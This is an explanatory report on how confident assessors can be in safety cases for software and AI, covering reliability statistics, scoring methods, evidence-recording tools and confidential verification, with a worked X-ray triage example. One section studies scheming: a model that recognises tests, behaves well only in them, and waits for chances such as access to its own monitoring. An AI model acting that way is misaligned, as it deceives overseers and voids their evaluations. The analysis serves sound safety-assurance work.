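A miss rate of 2%, or even 0.1%, is high by the standards of safety engineering. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. They do not think this is excessive, because a system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many systems that could fail this way.

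Now suppose an observer starts with no knowledge of a program, and the program runs for $t_0$ hours without failing. Littlewood and Strigini show that the observer's probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing should be:

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance that it will run for another 1,000. To get a 50% chance of a billion more hours, an observer would have to watch it run without a failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. The observer can avoid this only by starting with strong beliefs about the program. For example, an observer who tests for 1,000 hours and wants a 50% chance of a million more has to believe before testing that the program will last roughly a million hours.

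Finding and fixing faults doesn't help enough either, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later fixes tend to improve reliability less. In test data from a command and control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total running time rose nearly twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

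Developers can offer other evidence, but Littlewood and Strigini find that it adds less than one might hope:

- **A good record.** If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is 11/12, or about 92%.
- **A backup written by another team.** Separate teams' programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so two programs together are less reliable than they would be if they failed independently.
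- **A mathematical proof.** A proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

Combining these does increase confidence, but in their view not by enough to reach one failure in a billion hours.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a top claim for frontier AI that sets a limit of one catastrophe in ten million years. Supporting that limit directly at 95% confidence would take about 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe. Developers therefore have to argue from other evidence, and those arguments may be wrong.

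### Allowing for the chance that the claim is wrong

An assessor who is 95% sure of the X-ray claim still has to decide what to do about the other 5%. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, include it in the risk. Let *c* be the chance that the claim is true, *q* the claimed rate, and *w* the worst rate the assessor thinks possible if the claim is false. Then:

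$$\text{chance of missing the next urgent scan} \le c\,q + (1-c)\,w$$

If the assessor cannot rule out even that the software misses every urgent scan, *w* is 1 and the bound is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 1, or 6.9%. This equals the 5% doubt plus the 2% miss rate, minus their overlap (0.05 + 0.02 − 0.001). The hospital thought it was buying software that misses at most one urgent scan in 50, but the assessor can only say that the chance of a miss is at most about one in 14.

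Most of that 6.9% comes from the assessor's 5% doubt. If the company improves its claim from 2% to 0.1% and the assessor is still 95% sure, the bound falls only to 5.1%. If the company leaves the claim at 2% but gives the assessor enough evidence to be 99% sure, the bound falls to 3%. So a client should usually ask for better evidence before asking for a lower number.

Ruling out the worst cases also lowers the bound. If a trial at the hospital convinces everyone that the miss rate cannot exceed 10%, *w* becomes 0.1 and the bound is 2.4%. Ruling out a miss rate above 10% takes far fewer scans than establishing a rate of 2%.

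A similar problem came up in the early 1990s during the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recall that experts could not agree whether the evidence showed that the software in its main protection system would fail at most once in 10,000 demands. A review of the whole plant found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be enough, partly because the engineers could make a stronger claim for a simpler backup system. The regulators accepted that figure, and later testing supported it with high confidence.

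Under the formula, someone who is 99% sure that a system's chance of failure is at most one in 10,000, and can rule out nothing if that is wrong, gets a bound of about one in 100. To get a bound of one in 1,000, they would have to be more than 99.9% sure. At one stage, people seemed to think that being fairly confident of one in 10,000 was enough to safely treat one in 1,000 as certain.

The bound improves as the system runs without accidents. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini give the example of a system whose assessors are 80% confident that it fails at most once in 100,000 demands. After 1,000 demands without an accident, the assessors can believe a bound of about one in 10,000. This supports the common practice of introducing a new system in small numbers and watching it closely. Bishop and his colleagues would like companies and regulators to study how often accepted safety claims have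 turned out to be wrong, and by how much, because assessors now have to guess *c* and *w*.

The 95% confidence in the sample-size formula accounts only for bad luck in the choice of scans. The assessor's 95% also has to account for wrong labels, unreported tests and anything else that could make the claim false, so 149 clean scans are not enough by themselves to make anyone 95% sure.

### Doubt across many subclaims

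Suppose a claim rests on ten subclaims, all of which must be true, and an assessor is 95% sure of each. If the subclaims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%.

They may not be independent. If the same mistake would make all ten false together, the chance is 95%. If the doubts never overlap, so that at most one subclaim is ever false, they add up to 50% and the chance is only 50%. An assessor who knows nothing about how the subclaims are related can therefore rely only on the lower bound:

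$$P(\text{all true}) \ge 1-(d_1+d_2+\dots+d_n)$$

Each *d* is the doubt about one subclaim, here 0.05. To be 95% confident in the overall claim, the assessor needs 99.5% confidence in each of the ten subclaims.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies both calculations to part of the cyber template. The claim is that the company would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days, with one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to withdraw the model. With illustrative confidences of 48%, 81% and 56% in these steps, multiplication gives 22% and the lower bound is zero. This part of the case has seven components, including the links between evidence and claims, and each would need about 99.3% confidence for the whole to reach 95%. The paper wrongly describes the lower bound as assuming independence. The bound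 is so low because it holds however the subclaims are related.

Nobody has 99.3% confidence that a company will spot every new kind of cyberattack within a day. The calculation also gives lower scores to more careful arguments. If the X-ray company adds a subclaim about image compression that everyone had overlooked, the total falls even though the argument is better.

The input figures are another weak point because they are mostly opinions. The paper tries using language models as the panel in a Delphi exercise, a method for collecting estimates from experts. This may be easier to reproduce than human judgement, as the paper suggests, but a panel can give the same wrong answer every time.

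### Scoring a whole argument

Researchers have proposed many other, more elaborate ways to turn an argument into a score. Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway, examined 12 of them in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). They reproduced the published examples where they could, changed some details, and looked for implausible results, which they found for nine of the methods. Of the other three, two had no example they could reproduce, and the third's example was unsuitable for this test.

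In one example, there was evidence that engineers had dealt with each of 21 hazards, and the method scored the support for the safety claim at 0.80. When Graydon and Holloway made the evidence for one hazard strongly negative, the score fell only to 0.77, which still counted as acceptable. They then relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the score fell to 0.08.

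With another method, cutting confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence that the system was safe only from 90% to 86%. A third method rated a hazard log on whether the engineers worked independently, whether records showed who attended the hazard meetings, and whether there was information on the engineers' competence. Because the method didn't consider what that information showed, a log produced by two engineers with a well-documented history of incompetence could get the top rating.

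These failures don't prove that a method would do badly on ordinary cases, but there was little evidence that any of them did well. The best evidence Graydon and Holloway found was an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that a method would lead to more accurate assessments. They suggest checking whether different people get similar scores for the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for one system get similar scores, and whether systems with low scores have more accidents. The first check is not enough, since a method that rated every argument "medium" would pass it.

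*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) is the fullest reply. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend multiplying confidence levels or adding up doubts for general use. Instead, they choose a formula based on why the argument has several subclaims. The table applies four of their formulas to subclaims held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

| How the subclaims are related | Calculation | Confidence in the main claim |
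|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and nobody knows how they are related | 100% minus the sum of the doubts | At least 55% |
| All must be true, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each covers a different share of the risk (50%, 30% and 20%) | Weighted average | 86.5% |
| Each supports the same claim in a different way, with independent doubts | 100% minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

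The choice of formula matters more here than small errors in the figures. The X-ray company's subclaims about test data, scanner types, staff use and updates must all be true, so they belong in the first two rows. A company might use an average instead to get a better score. An average can reasonably estimate whether the software will work on the next scan, which comes from only one type of scanner, but it doesn't show whether the software meets the 2% limit on every type.

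The last row can also mislead. Two tests by separate teams look independent, but if both teams used the same radiologists' labels, errors in those labels would spoil both tests. Bloomfield and Rushby handle this by adding a claim that the two kinds of support are independent, and multiplying the combined confidence by their confidence in that claim. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence and code analysis gives 90%, which combine to 99.5%. With 90% confidence in the added claim, the total drops to 89.5%, less than testing alone gives. That seems too harsh, since the test results would still provide support even if the two kinds of support were related.

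Bloomfield and Rushby reply to the NASA counterexamples that nobody should calculate anything until reviewers have checked the logic and dealt with the defeaters. Reviewers would reject an argument with 0.1% confidence in its list of hazards before scoring it. This is a fair defence of Assurance 2.0, but it means that reviewers have to catch the bad argument without help from the score. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that their own formulas are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. They answer with derivations and worked examples rather than the experiments that Graydon and Holloway asked for.

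Bloomfield and Rushby still see some use for numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, and a percentage might have exposed the disagreement. But before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on unjustified risk figures while engineers had serious doubts that they had not put into numbers. In a March 2026 revision of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby (2026) recommend the calculation as an additional tool for comparing cost with confidence and for seeing where an argument is weakest. For the X-ray hospital, finding the weakest point is probably the more valuable use. A score of 86% means little, but it helps to know that most of the doubt comes from the portable scanners.

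### From scores to understanding

Some of the same researchers have since considered the person who has to act on the score. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that an AI can now write a coherent safety case that nobody at the company understands. They want the decision-maker to sign a statement that they understand the case well enough to decide, and to support it by explaining the case, predicting what would happen if something changed, and challenging it. The statement would also list what the decision-maker does not understand and whether that matters.

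They also look for simplifications in the argument and ask whether each is true enough for the decision at hand. For example, the assumption that scans are independent is never exactly true, but this matters little if most patients have one scan and a lot if most have three.

Barrett and colleagues' main trial concerns a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. In its safety case, the company claims that the chance of unacceptable harm in three months is less than 1 in 10,000. By the zero-failure formula, supporting that directly at 95% confidence would take about 30,000 harm-free periods of three months, or 7,500 years, so the company has to rely on argument. Barrett and colleagues devised tests of the decision-maker's understanding but did not try them on anyone, so they don't yet know whether the tests work. They also found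 that such a company would benefit from a safety case for the AI model itself, which it could build into its own, but that frontier developers do not currently provide one.

### When a model may notice the test

The harm in that trial comes from scheming, in which a model hides its real aims and so has a reason to behave well in tests. The X-ray software processes a test scan the same way as a patient's scan, but a general-purpose model may notice clues that a task is artificial. Outside reviewers have raised this doubt about real safety tests.

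Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of its tests and always behaves well in those. In the rest, and in real use, it misbehaves at a rate *b*. The testers then see misbehaviour at a rate of only (1 − *r*) × *b*, so whatever upper bound they calculate, they have to divide it by 1 − *r* to get a bound on *b*:

$$b \le \frac{\text{upper bound from the tests}}{1-r}$$

If the model passes 2,995 tests without misbehaving, the testers would normally claim that it misbehaves at most 0.1% of the time. If it recognised 90% of them as tests, they can claim only a limit of 1%, and if it recognised 99%, only a limit of 10%. If it recognised all of them, the tests provide no evidence about how it behaves in use, however many there were.

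The testers don't know *r*. They can count how often the model's output mentions that it might be in a test, but the model may also detect a test without mentioning it. The tests are not independent either, because a clue shared by all of them, such as a made-up company name, could let the model identify every one as a test.

Testers can make *r* smaller by taking tasks from records of real use. The developer can also monitor the model after release, when there is no test to notice, and count the time without incidents as evidence, using the method Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini describe. But a model waiting for a rare opportunity, such as access to its own monitoring system, could run for months without an incident only because the opportunity had not come up.

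## Projects that produce evidence during development

An assessor can only use evidence that somebody kept. Suppose an engineer at the X-ray company removed 3,000 blurred scans from the training data two years ago, most of them from portable machines, because the radiologists could not agree on the labels. That decision may explain why the software misses so many urgent portable scans. If the engineer has since left and wrote nothing down, the company can only guess why the software misses them.

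Gathering evidence late is also expensive. The company could have fixed the problem before training by collecting more portable scans. Now that it has sold the software to 40 hospitals, it has to collect the scans, retrain the model, test it again and replace every copy. GE Research (2022) said that recertifying critical software after modest code changes can take a year and cost $5 million. The figure comes from a press release for GE's own project to reduce that cost, so it may be high.

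Confirmation bias is also harder to resist once the product is finished. *DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) notes that gaps found so late are likely to cost too much to fix, and a writer who knows that nobody will pay for a redesign has little reason to look for a fault that needs one. The Nimrod's safety case came more than 30 years after the aircraft first flew, and the official inquiry, quoted by Shankar and Bhatt in *Software Assurance*, found a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway".

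Testing the finished product can't make up for missing records. *Systemic Assurance* (Scherlis, Aldrich and colleagues, 2015), a Carnegie Mellon project for the US Defense Department, gives the example of a timing fault that appears once in a million runs. A single test will almost certainly miss it. But if a thousand processors each run the code every millisecond, the fault will appear about once a second. Evaluators might find it by inspecting the code, but suppliers often prevent this to protect their intellectual property.

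In a 2015 report, Scherlis and his colleagues want developers to record evidence as they work in the programming tools they already use. An evaluator could then assess a component once and fingerprint it, and later buyers could reuse the result. They also warn against rewarding companies for following a process, because a company may then avoid examining its product too closely. Their draft criteria for judging an assurance method include how much of a supplier's intellectual property evaluators need to see. The report mostly sets out aims and criteria, so it does not show that the approach works.

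In *Assurance Based Development of Critical Systems* (2007), Graydon, Knight and Strunk went further and let the safety case guide the design. Developers build the system and its safety case together, and when choosing a technology, they ask which option would best support the claims they need to make. They can then save expensive methods, such as mathematical proof, for the parts that need them. The X-ray company might choose a model that marks the suspicious area on each scan over one that gives only a score, because a radiologist can check the mark. The paper includes a case study, but one case study can't show that the method works better than ordinary development.

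### DesCert

DesCert, short for "Design for Certification", applies similar ideas to conventional safety-critical software. SRI International, a Californian research institute, ran it with Honeywell and the University of Washington. The US defence research agency DARPA funded it, partly because engineers have to evaluate a component again in every system that uses it, according to DARPA's *Automated Rapid Certification Of Software*. The team's main example was a fail-safe module that makes a small drone hover, fly back or land if it runs low on battery, loses its GPS signal or contact with the ground, or leaves its permitted area.

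The team first wrote the requirements in CLEAR, a restricted form of English that software can analyse. This exposed a gap in the original plan, under which the drone would fly back to its launch point when the battery was low. The drone can't find its way back without GPS, so the team added a rule that it must land immediately if the battery is low and GPS is unavailable. The plan also lacked detail on what to do when several things fail at once, so the team ranked the failures, with the battery first.

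A requirement also depends on assumptions about the world outside the software. Shankar and colleagues give the example of a thermostat. If the thermometer takes a reading ten times a second, the message takes up to a tenth of a second to reach the controller, and the controller acts twice a second, the heater may respond about 0.7 seconds late. The claim that the room stays warm enough must therefore assume a limit on how fast the room can cool.

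A tool called Text2Test then checked the drone's requirements for conflicts, ambiguities and situations that no rule covered. It found gaps in coverage but no conflicts. It also wrote tests from the requirements. The drone's behaviour changes at battery levels of 50 and 20, so the tests included 50.01, 49.99, 20.01 and 19.99, because programming mistakes often show up at such boundaries.

Another tool, Sally, tries to prove that the requirements guarantee a stated property, and can produce a counterexample if they don't. Sally verified four properties, including that the drone must not stay in normal flight when its battery is below a certain level.

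The last group of tools examines the code. One writes tests, and another monitors the code as it runs and reports patterns that held throughout the observed runs. When a programmer changes the code, the workflow can rerun these tools and store the results in a database, linked to the code version and the relevant requirements.

The stored details can matter more than the main result. In a small demonstration program, the test-writing tool produced 885 tests and recorded that none revealed an error. But the tool was set not to output tests that reveal errors, so the zero means very little. A reader can discover this only because the record includes the tool's settings.

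DesCert demonstrated a way of working but did not measure its benefits. By 2022, the automatic workflow ran only two of the evidence tools, and the team had not systematically collected evidence from the drone's code. Nobody had certified that the translation from CLEAR into Sally's language preserved the meaning of the requirements. The team hoped to compare costs once it had enough data. In *Continuous Safety & Security Evidence Generation, Curation and Assurance Case Construction*, Shankar, Kim and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to an industrial aviation example, which they also describe as a demonstration.

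### The Evidential Tool Bus

A large safety case may need results from dozens of tools in several organisations. Rushby (2012), in *HACMS Ground Team Integration*, said that engineers typically connected these tools with one-off scripts, which made it almost impossible to replicate someone else's results. Yet a company such as Airbus might have to revisit a design 50 years later. SRI addressed this problem with the Evidential Tool Bus, a network of servers that run tools on request and record the results as claims.

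Suppose the X-ray company queries the bus for version 3.1's miss rate on a certain set of scans. The bus finds a server with the right testing tool, runs the tool and adds the result to a table of claims. It identifies every file by name and by a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The company also writes rules that combine claims, for example that the 2% claim holds if the labels, the scanner types and the miss rates have all passed their checks. *The Semantics of Datalog for the Evidential Tool Bus* (Cruanes, Heymans and colleagues, 2014) uses one simple logic language both to define the work and to represent the argument, so the record of what ran also documents the reasoning.

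Each claim names the person or tool that vouches for it. Rushby's examples are "proved by PVS", a proof-checking program, and "John says it's so". The bus cannot inspect the contents of either claim. John may still be wrong, but a reader can see where the argument depends on him. Users can also set different standards for different stages, such as accepting the first tool's answer during design and requiring several tools to agree before certification.

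A newer version uses digital signatures to authenticate claims. *Evidential Transactions with Cyberlogic* (Ruess and Shankar, 2023) sets out the logic behind it, in which a validly signed statement can still be false. The users decide whose signature to accept for which claims. The hospital could accept the company's signature on the version records but require the assessor's on the miss rate.

A team can get some of the benefit with a much simpler setup. Guidance from the Eclipse Foundation, an open-source software organisation, describes scripts that run the tests that support a statement and score the statement by the share that pass. This improves on a written assurance that somebody ran the tests, but the score is not the probability that the statement is true.

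### Arguments that are cheap to attack

Natarajan Shankar, who led DesCert, also thinks developers should make their arguments easy to challenge. In *Composing High-Assurance Software with the Evidential Tool Bus*, Shankar calls an argument efficient if a reader can easily identify its flaws. A sceptical reviewer should be able to find them by examining one step at a time, without testing the whole system. If reviewers find no flaws in such an argument, it deserves more trust than one nobody could follow.

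His example is again the Nimrod, in which a pipe carrying air at 470°C ran dangerously close to a fuel tank. The long safety case drew attention away from this. If the case had been based on a simple rule, that fuel must never meet a source of ignition outside the engine's combustion chamber, an inspector could easily have spotted the violation.

The X-ray company could use the same approach to show that its software cannot delete scans. The hospital could run the software from an account that has no permission to delete anything. An assessor can test this by trying to delete a scan, and the result holds for later versions as long as the account stays the same. If the company relied on a line-by-line code review instead, an assessor would have to repeat it after each update. Other programs use the same permission system, so the hospital would also learn of a problem if it failed in any of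 them.

This works well for claims about what software can reach or change, but less well for claims about what a model recognises. Nobody can write a precise rule for how a collapsed lung looks in an image, which is why the company trained a model. The company can put simple, checkable limits around the model, but it still needs a large test to support the 2% claim.

### AMLAS and machine learning

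*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2021), by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York, sets out a method for assuring machine learning called AMLAS. The method expands the model level of York's later BIG argument into six stages. At each stage, developers produce evidence and part of the safety argument.

| Stage | Main evidence | X-ray example |
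|---|---|---|
| Scope | Description of the system, its surroundings and the model's role | The software orders the queue, and a radiologist reads every scan |
| Safety requirements | Requirements for the model and a review of them | Miss at most 2% of urgent scans on each type of scanner, including tilted or dark images |
| Data | Data requirements with reasons, a log of how the team gathered the data, and checks on the result | A minimum number of portable scans, and a note on why the engineer removed blurred ones |
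| Training | Log of design choices and internal test results | Why the team penalised missed scans more heavily than false alarms |
| Verification | Results on data kept from the developers | Miss rates for each type of scanner |
| Deployment | Tests in the full system and a log of possible errors | What happens when the archive compresses an image |

The data stage could have prevented the problem with portable scanners. Under AMLAS, developers check whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. A requirement for, say, 400 urgent test scans from each type of scanner would have shown that 60 from portable scanners were too few. The log would also have recorded why the blurred scans were removed.

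Keeping the verification data from the developers matters because people who know the test tend to fix the particular scans in it instead of the general weakness. An outside assessor could hold the data, which would also make it harder for the company to report only its best run.

AMLAS requires the team to justify its 2% requirement, but people who understand the hospital still have to judge the number. The team also has to do most of the work by hand. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (Sorokin, Bouchekir et al., 2024) points out that AMLAS doesn't discuss software support for building the case or maintaining it after a change.

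### Processes from MITRE and DNV

*AI Assurance* (Robbins, Eris and colleagues, 2024), from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, describes a four-step process that covers the whole system. The team finds out what could go wrong, ranks the risks, tests the important ones and then reduces them. It repeats these steps until the remaining risk is acceptable. It records everything in an assurance plan, which also specifies who will monitor the system and which changes will require a new assessment.

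MITRE tried the process in five short pilots. In the most detailed one, a team built a prototype hospital robot that finds a patient and measures vital signs with a camera. The team worried most that the robot might record results under the wrong patient's name or get lost. They redesigned the software so that the robot would mix up patients only if several unlikely failures happened together. They also added a second positioning system, similar to indoor GPS.

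These additions could also fail, so the team repeated the steps and identified 58 risks in the completed system. It tested them in simulation, on the robot and with human participants, and concluded that it had controlled them adequately. Robbins and colleagues don't report failure rates, so readers cannot check that conclusion. The team also wrote a plan for handling later changes but did not put it into practice.

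Machine-learning teams often have automatic systems for retraining, releasing and monitoring models. DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, proposes in *AssuranceOps* that the safety case be connected to those systems, so that a new model, new data or a detected problem prompts the team to review the affected claims. For a ship's camera system, the team would need to review a claim about safe navigation in fog if the camera lens had deteriorated or the ship had started using an unfamiliar port.

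DNV says this can avoid costly recertification by limiting the work to the affected parts. That seems plausible, but DNV sells assurance services and gives no figures for time saved or faults found.

### One update to the X-ray software

Sorokin and colleagues tried a similar idea on a self-parking car, using the Evidential Tool Bus. The car detects obstacles with a learned model, and its main requirement is not to hit a pedestrian while moving. When the requirements change, the bus first rechecks the claims that use them directly, such as the claim that the requirements are valid. It rechecks claims further along, such as those about the detector, only if the first round changed something they depend on.

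They demonstrated this on parts of a safety case and didn't measure any savings. Their published code also shows how an automatic case can mislead. The program that connects the testing tool to the bus records a claim once the tool has run, even though the files supporting the claim include failed tests. A complete set of claims therefore shows only that the steps ran, so someone still has to read the results.

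Suppose the X-ray company adds 4,000 portable scans to its training data and retrains the model as version 3.2, without changing the rest of the software.

| Evidence for version 3.1 | After the update | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' labels on the test scans | Keep | The labels describe the scans, not the model |
| Check that no test patient is in the training data | Redo for the new scans | Some of the 4,000 may come from test patients |
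| Miss rate for each type of scanner | Redo for every type | Retraining can change how the model handles any scan |
| Urgency setting and false-alarm rate | Redo | The new model may score the same scan differently |
| Test that the software's account cannot delete scans | Keep if the account is the same | The permissions do not depend on the model |
| Logs of how staff used the software | Keep in part | Routines carry over, but more false alarms could change them |

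The company needs new portable scans because it had only 60 urgent ones and used their results to decide what to fix. If version 3.2 misses three of 400 new urgent scans, that result is just good enough to support the 2% claim for portable machines.

The other 940 urgent test scans came from fixed machines. Version 3.1 missed nine of them, which puts the upper bound on its miss rate at about 1.7% with 95% confidence. If version 3.2 misses 14, the bound rises to about 2.3%, and the company loses support for its claim about fixed machines even though the update fixed its claim about portable ones. It would not have found this out if it had tested only scans from portable machines. The company can't keep retraining until the model does well on the same 940 scans, because that amounts to running many tests and reporting the best.

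If a scanner manufacturer alters how its machines process images, the miss rate on those machines is out of date, even though the software is still version 3.2. An automatic system will detect this only if someone has recorded that the miss rate depends on the scanner's settings.

Nobody yet knows how much work such records save. GE's year and $5 million would be a baseline, but none of these projects reports comparing the costs and missed faults of two teams making the same change, one with the new method and one without. The projects show that engineers can build the tools and follow the steps. The drone's missing GPS rule is good evidence that writing precise requirements can expose a real gap, but a careful reader might have found it anyway.

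### Models without a specification

These methods assume that developers can say what a system should do before they build it. Developers of large general-purpose models discover many of the models' abilities only after training, so they can't specify how much data an unplanned ability needs or test every use that customers will find.

The developer can still specify in advance some things the model must not do, such as help someone make a biological weapon. It can also test the model at intervals during training and record who decided to continue after a worrying result. No list of forbidden abilities will be complete, so the developer also has to search for unexpected abilities after training and add any new hazards to the safety case.

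Updates are also harder, because a developer that retrains a general-purpose model to make it better at programming can't assume that the model's refusals or medical answers have stayed the same. The developer may keep its evidence about physical and computer security, but it has to repeat most tests of the model's behaviour. A company that builds X-ray software on such a model can still apply AMLAS to its own narrow task, as long as the supplier tells it when the model changes.

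An assessor would learn far more from the developer's training logs and data records than from a list of final scores. Those records also reveal the data and methods that the developer most wants to keep from competitors.

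## Proving a property without revealing the product

The X-ray company does not want outsiders to see its training data or its model's weights, but the hospital cannot check some of the company's claims without them. The usual solution is to have an assessor examine them under a confidentiality agreement. Computer scientists have also tried to reduce the need to trust the assessor by using a machine or a mathematical proof to answer one agreed question while revealing as little else as possible.

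### The amanat protocol

In *Verification Across Intellectual Property Boundaries*, Chaki, Schallhart and Veith describe an early design for ordinary software, first published in 2007. They had in mind suppliers of Windows device drivers and car control software, who write human-readable source code but sell only the executable that computers run. The customer wants to run checking tools on the source code, but the supplier will not hand it over.

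An amanat was a noble hostage who guaranteed a contract. In the protocol, the hostage is a server. The customer decides which checks it runs, the supplier controls everything that leaves it, and it never returns to the customer. The exchange has eight steps:

1. The customer creates a pair of master keys, loads them onto the server and has it installed at the supplier's site. The supplier gets only the public key. From then on, every message to or from the server passes through the supplier.
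2. The customer creates a pair of session keys and sends them to the server. It encrypts the private one, so the supplier can forward it but not read it.
3. The two sides agree on a compiler, which turns source code into an executable, and a verifier, which is the set of checks the customer wants. The customer signs both tools. The supplier checks the signatures and passes the tools to the server, which checks them again.
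4. The server generates a supply of random numbers, encrypts each one with its own key and gives the encrypted numbers to the supplier.
5. The supplier sends the source code to the server.
6. The server compiles the code and runs the verifier, which produces a detailed report for the supplier and a short verdict for the customer. The server signs the executable and the verdict together, using the next random number. It sends everything to the supplier, along with the key that unlocks that number.
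7. The supplier repeats the compilation and the checks to confirm the results, and confirms that the signature used the promised random number. It then decides whether to forward the executable, the verdict and the signature.
8. The customer checks the signature.

Signatures of this kind contain random bits, and a dishonest server could choose bits that encode pieces of the source code. This scheme prevents that leak by making the server fix the bits before it sees the code. The supplier also cannot see the bits early, because it might use them to forge a signature.

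The first of two properties that Chaki and his colleagues prove is secrecy, meaning that the customer learns nothing about the source code beyond what the executable and the verdict already imply. Only the signature could carry extra information, and it depends only on the executable, the verdict, a key the customer made and a random number generated before the server received the code. This proof does not depend on the strength of any encryption.

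They also prove conformance, which means that if the customer accepts the signature, the executable and the verdict came from the same source code, except with negligible probability. The proof assumes that the supplier cannot break the encryption, forge signatures or open the server. A trusted third party could therefore host the server, or the supplier could keep it on site in a sealed box, with someone checking the seal before the product goes into use.

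The verifier can be almost any program whose output both sides accept. Chaki and colleagues list 13 uses, including checking a mathematical proof, looking for other companies' code and examining the record of past changes. For the X-ray software, the "source code" could be the training data and the training program, and "compiling" would mean training the model. The verifier could then report whether any test patient also appears in the training data, which the hospital cannot check itself. To check the server's work, the company would have to repeat the training exactly, which may be practical for a small model but not for one that takes months to train.

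The protocol has two weaknesses as a way of testing AI. First, the supplier can hold back a bad verdict, change the product and try again. This does no harm when the verdict is a mathematical proof, which is valid however many attempts it took, but in a test of miss rates the supplier would be reporting its best run. Second, the supplier has its own copy of the verifier, so if the hospital put its scans in it, the supplier could look at them and tune the product to them. The protocol protects the supplier's secrets from the customer, but in an AI test the customer also needs to keep its test data secret from the supplier.

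### A zero-knowledge proof of a test score

Zero-knowledge proofs show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Chaki and colleagues considered them but thought them impractical for checking software. The proofs suit neural networks better because a network's output comes from a long series of simple calculations. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) built a system that proves a hidden model's test results, described in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*.

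The developer starts by publishing a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then turns the model's calculations into equations. Suppose a tiny model has two secret weights, 2 and 5, and a scan consists of two numbers, 3 and 1. The score is 2 × 3 + 5 × 1, or 11. The developer can write this as a running total, where *w* is a weight, *x* is a number from the scan and *m* is the total so far:

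$$m_0 = 0, \qquad m_i = m_{i-1} + w_i x_i$$

The totals are 0, 6 and 11. The developer reveals the final 11 and proves that it knows weights and totals that satisfy both equations, and that those weights match the fingerprint. The hospital's computer can check the proof without receiving the 2, the 5 or the 6. A real model needs thousands or millions of equations, but the principle is the same.

For the X-ray test, the company publishes the fingerprint of version 3.1 before the hospital sends its scans. The company runs the model and produces a proof for each scan. The hospital checks the proofs, compares the outputs with its radiologists' labels and counts the misses. The fingerprint comes first because a company that already had the scans could train a model to do well on them.

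The hospital can hide the scans from the company only until the company has committed to its model. The company then needs them to run the model and build the proofs, so the hospital has to share patients' images and cannot use the same scans to test version 3.2. The company can keep the scans out of the published proof, which hides them from everyone else. Other cryptographic methods let a model run on encrypted inputs, but South and colleagues point out that these do not by themselves prove publicly that the calculation was correct.

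The parties also have to decide how much of the result to reveal. If the company provides a proof for each scan, the hospital can calculate the miss rate for each type of scanner. The company might prefer a single proof of the overall score, because a competitor could use the individual outputs to train a copy. But the hospital could then verify that the software missed 1.5% of urgent scans overall without learning that it missed 10% of those taken on portable machines.

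The main obstacle is the amount of computing needed to produce the proofs. South and colleagues needed 142 seconds to prove one output from a small image-generating model. If the X-ray software performs 3 billion operations per scan, which is plausible for an image model, it does about 240 times as much work as that model. They found that the computing needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of operations, so a proof for one scan would take more than nine hours. A test on 149 urgent scans would take one machine nearly two months and require almost four terabytes of memory.

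These are rough estimates from 2024 software, and more specialised systems are faster. In *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, Asokan cites a time of about 13 minutes for one inference with a system built for large language models. That could be acceptable for settling a dispute about a particular answer, but it is too slow for a test with thousands of prompts.

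The system rounds the model's numbers to make the proof manageable, so a scan near the urgency threshold could get a different result than in ordinary use. The system also relies on public parameters generated from secret random numbers, and anyone who kept all of those secrets could undermine the proofs. Many people therefore contribute to the parameters, which are safe as long as at least one contributor destroys their share of the secrets.

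### A hidden test in a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor that runs code the processor's owner cannot read or alter. It also produces a hardware attestation, which is a signed record of the code and data it used. It serves the same purpose as the amanat server without needing a locked room, and it can protect both sides' secrets.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a test of this kind and built a prototype. The X-ray test would run like this:

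1. The enclave starts from a published program and creates a new pair of keys. The chip signs a record of the program and the public key.
2. The hospital and the company each check that the signature belongs to the chip's manufacturer and that the program is the one they approved.
3. The company encrypts the weights of version 3.1 so that only the enclave can read them, and the hospital does the same with its scans and labels. The firm that owns the computer cannot read either.
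4. The enclave decrypts both, runs the software on every scan and counts the misses.
5. The enclave releases the counts with a signed record that contains fingerprints of the model, the scoring program and the scans.

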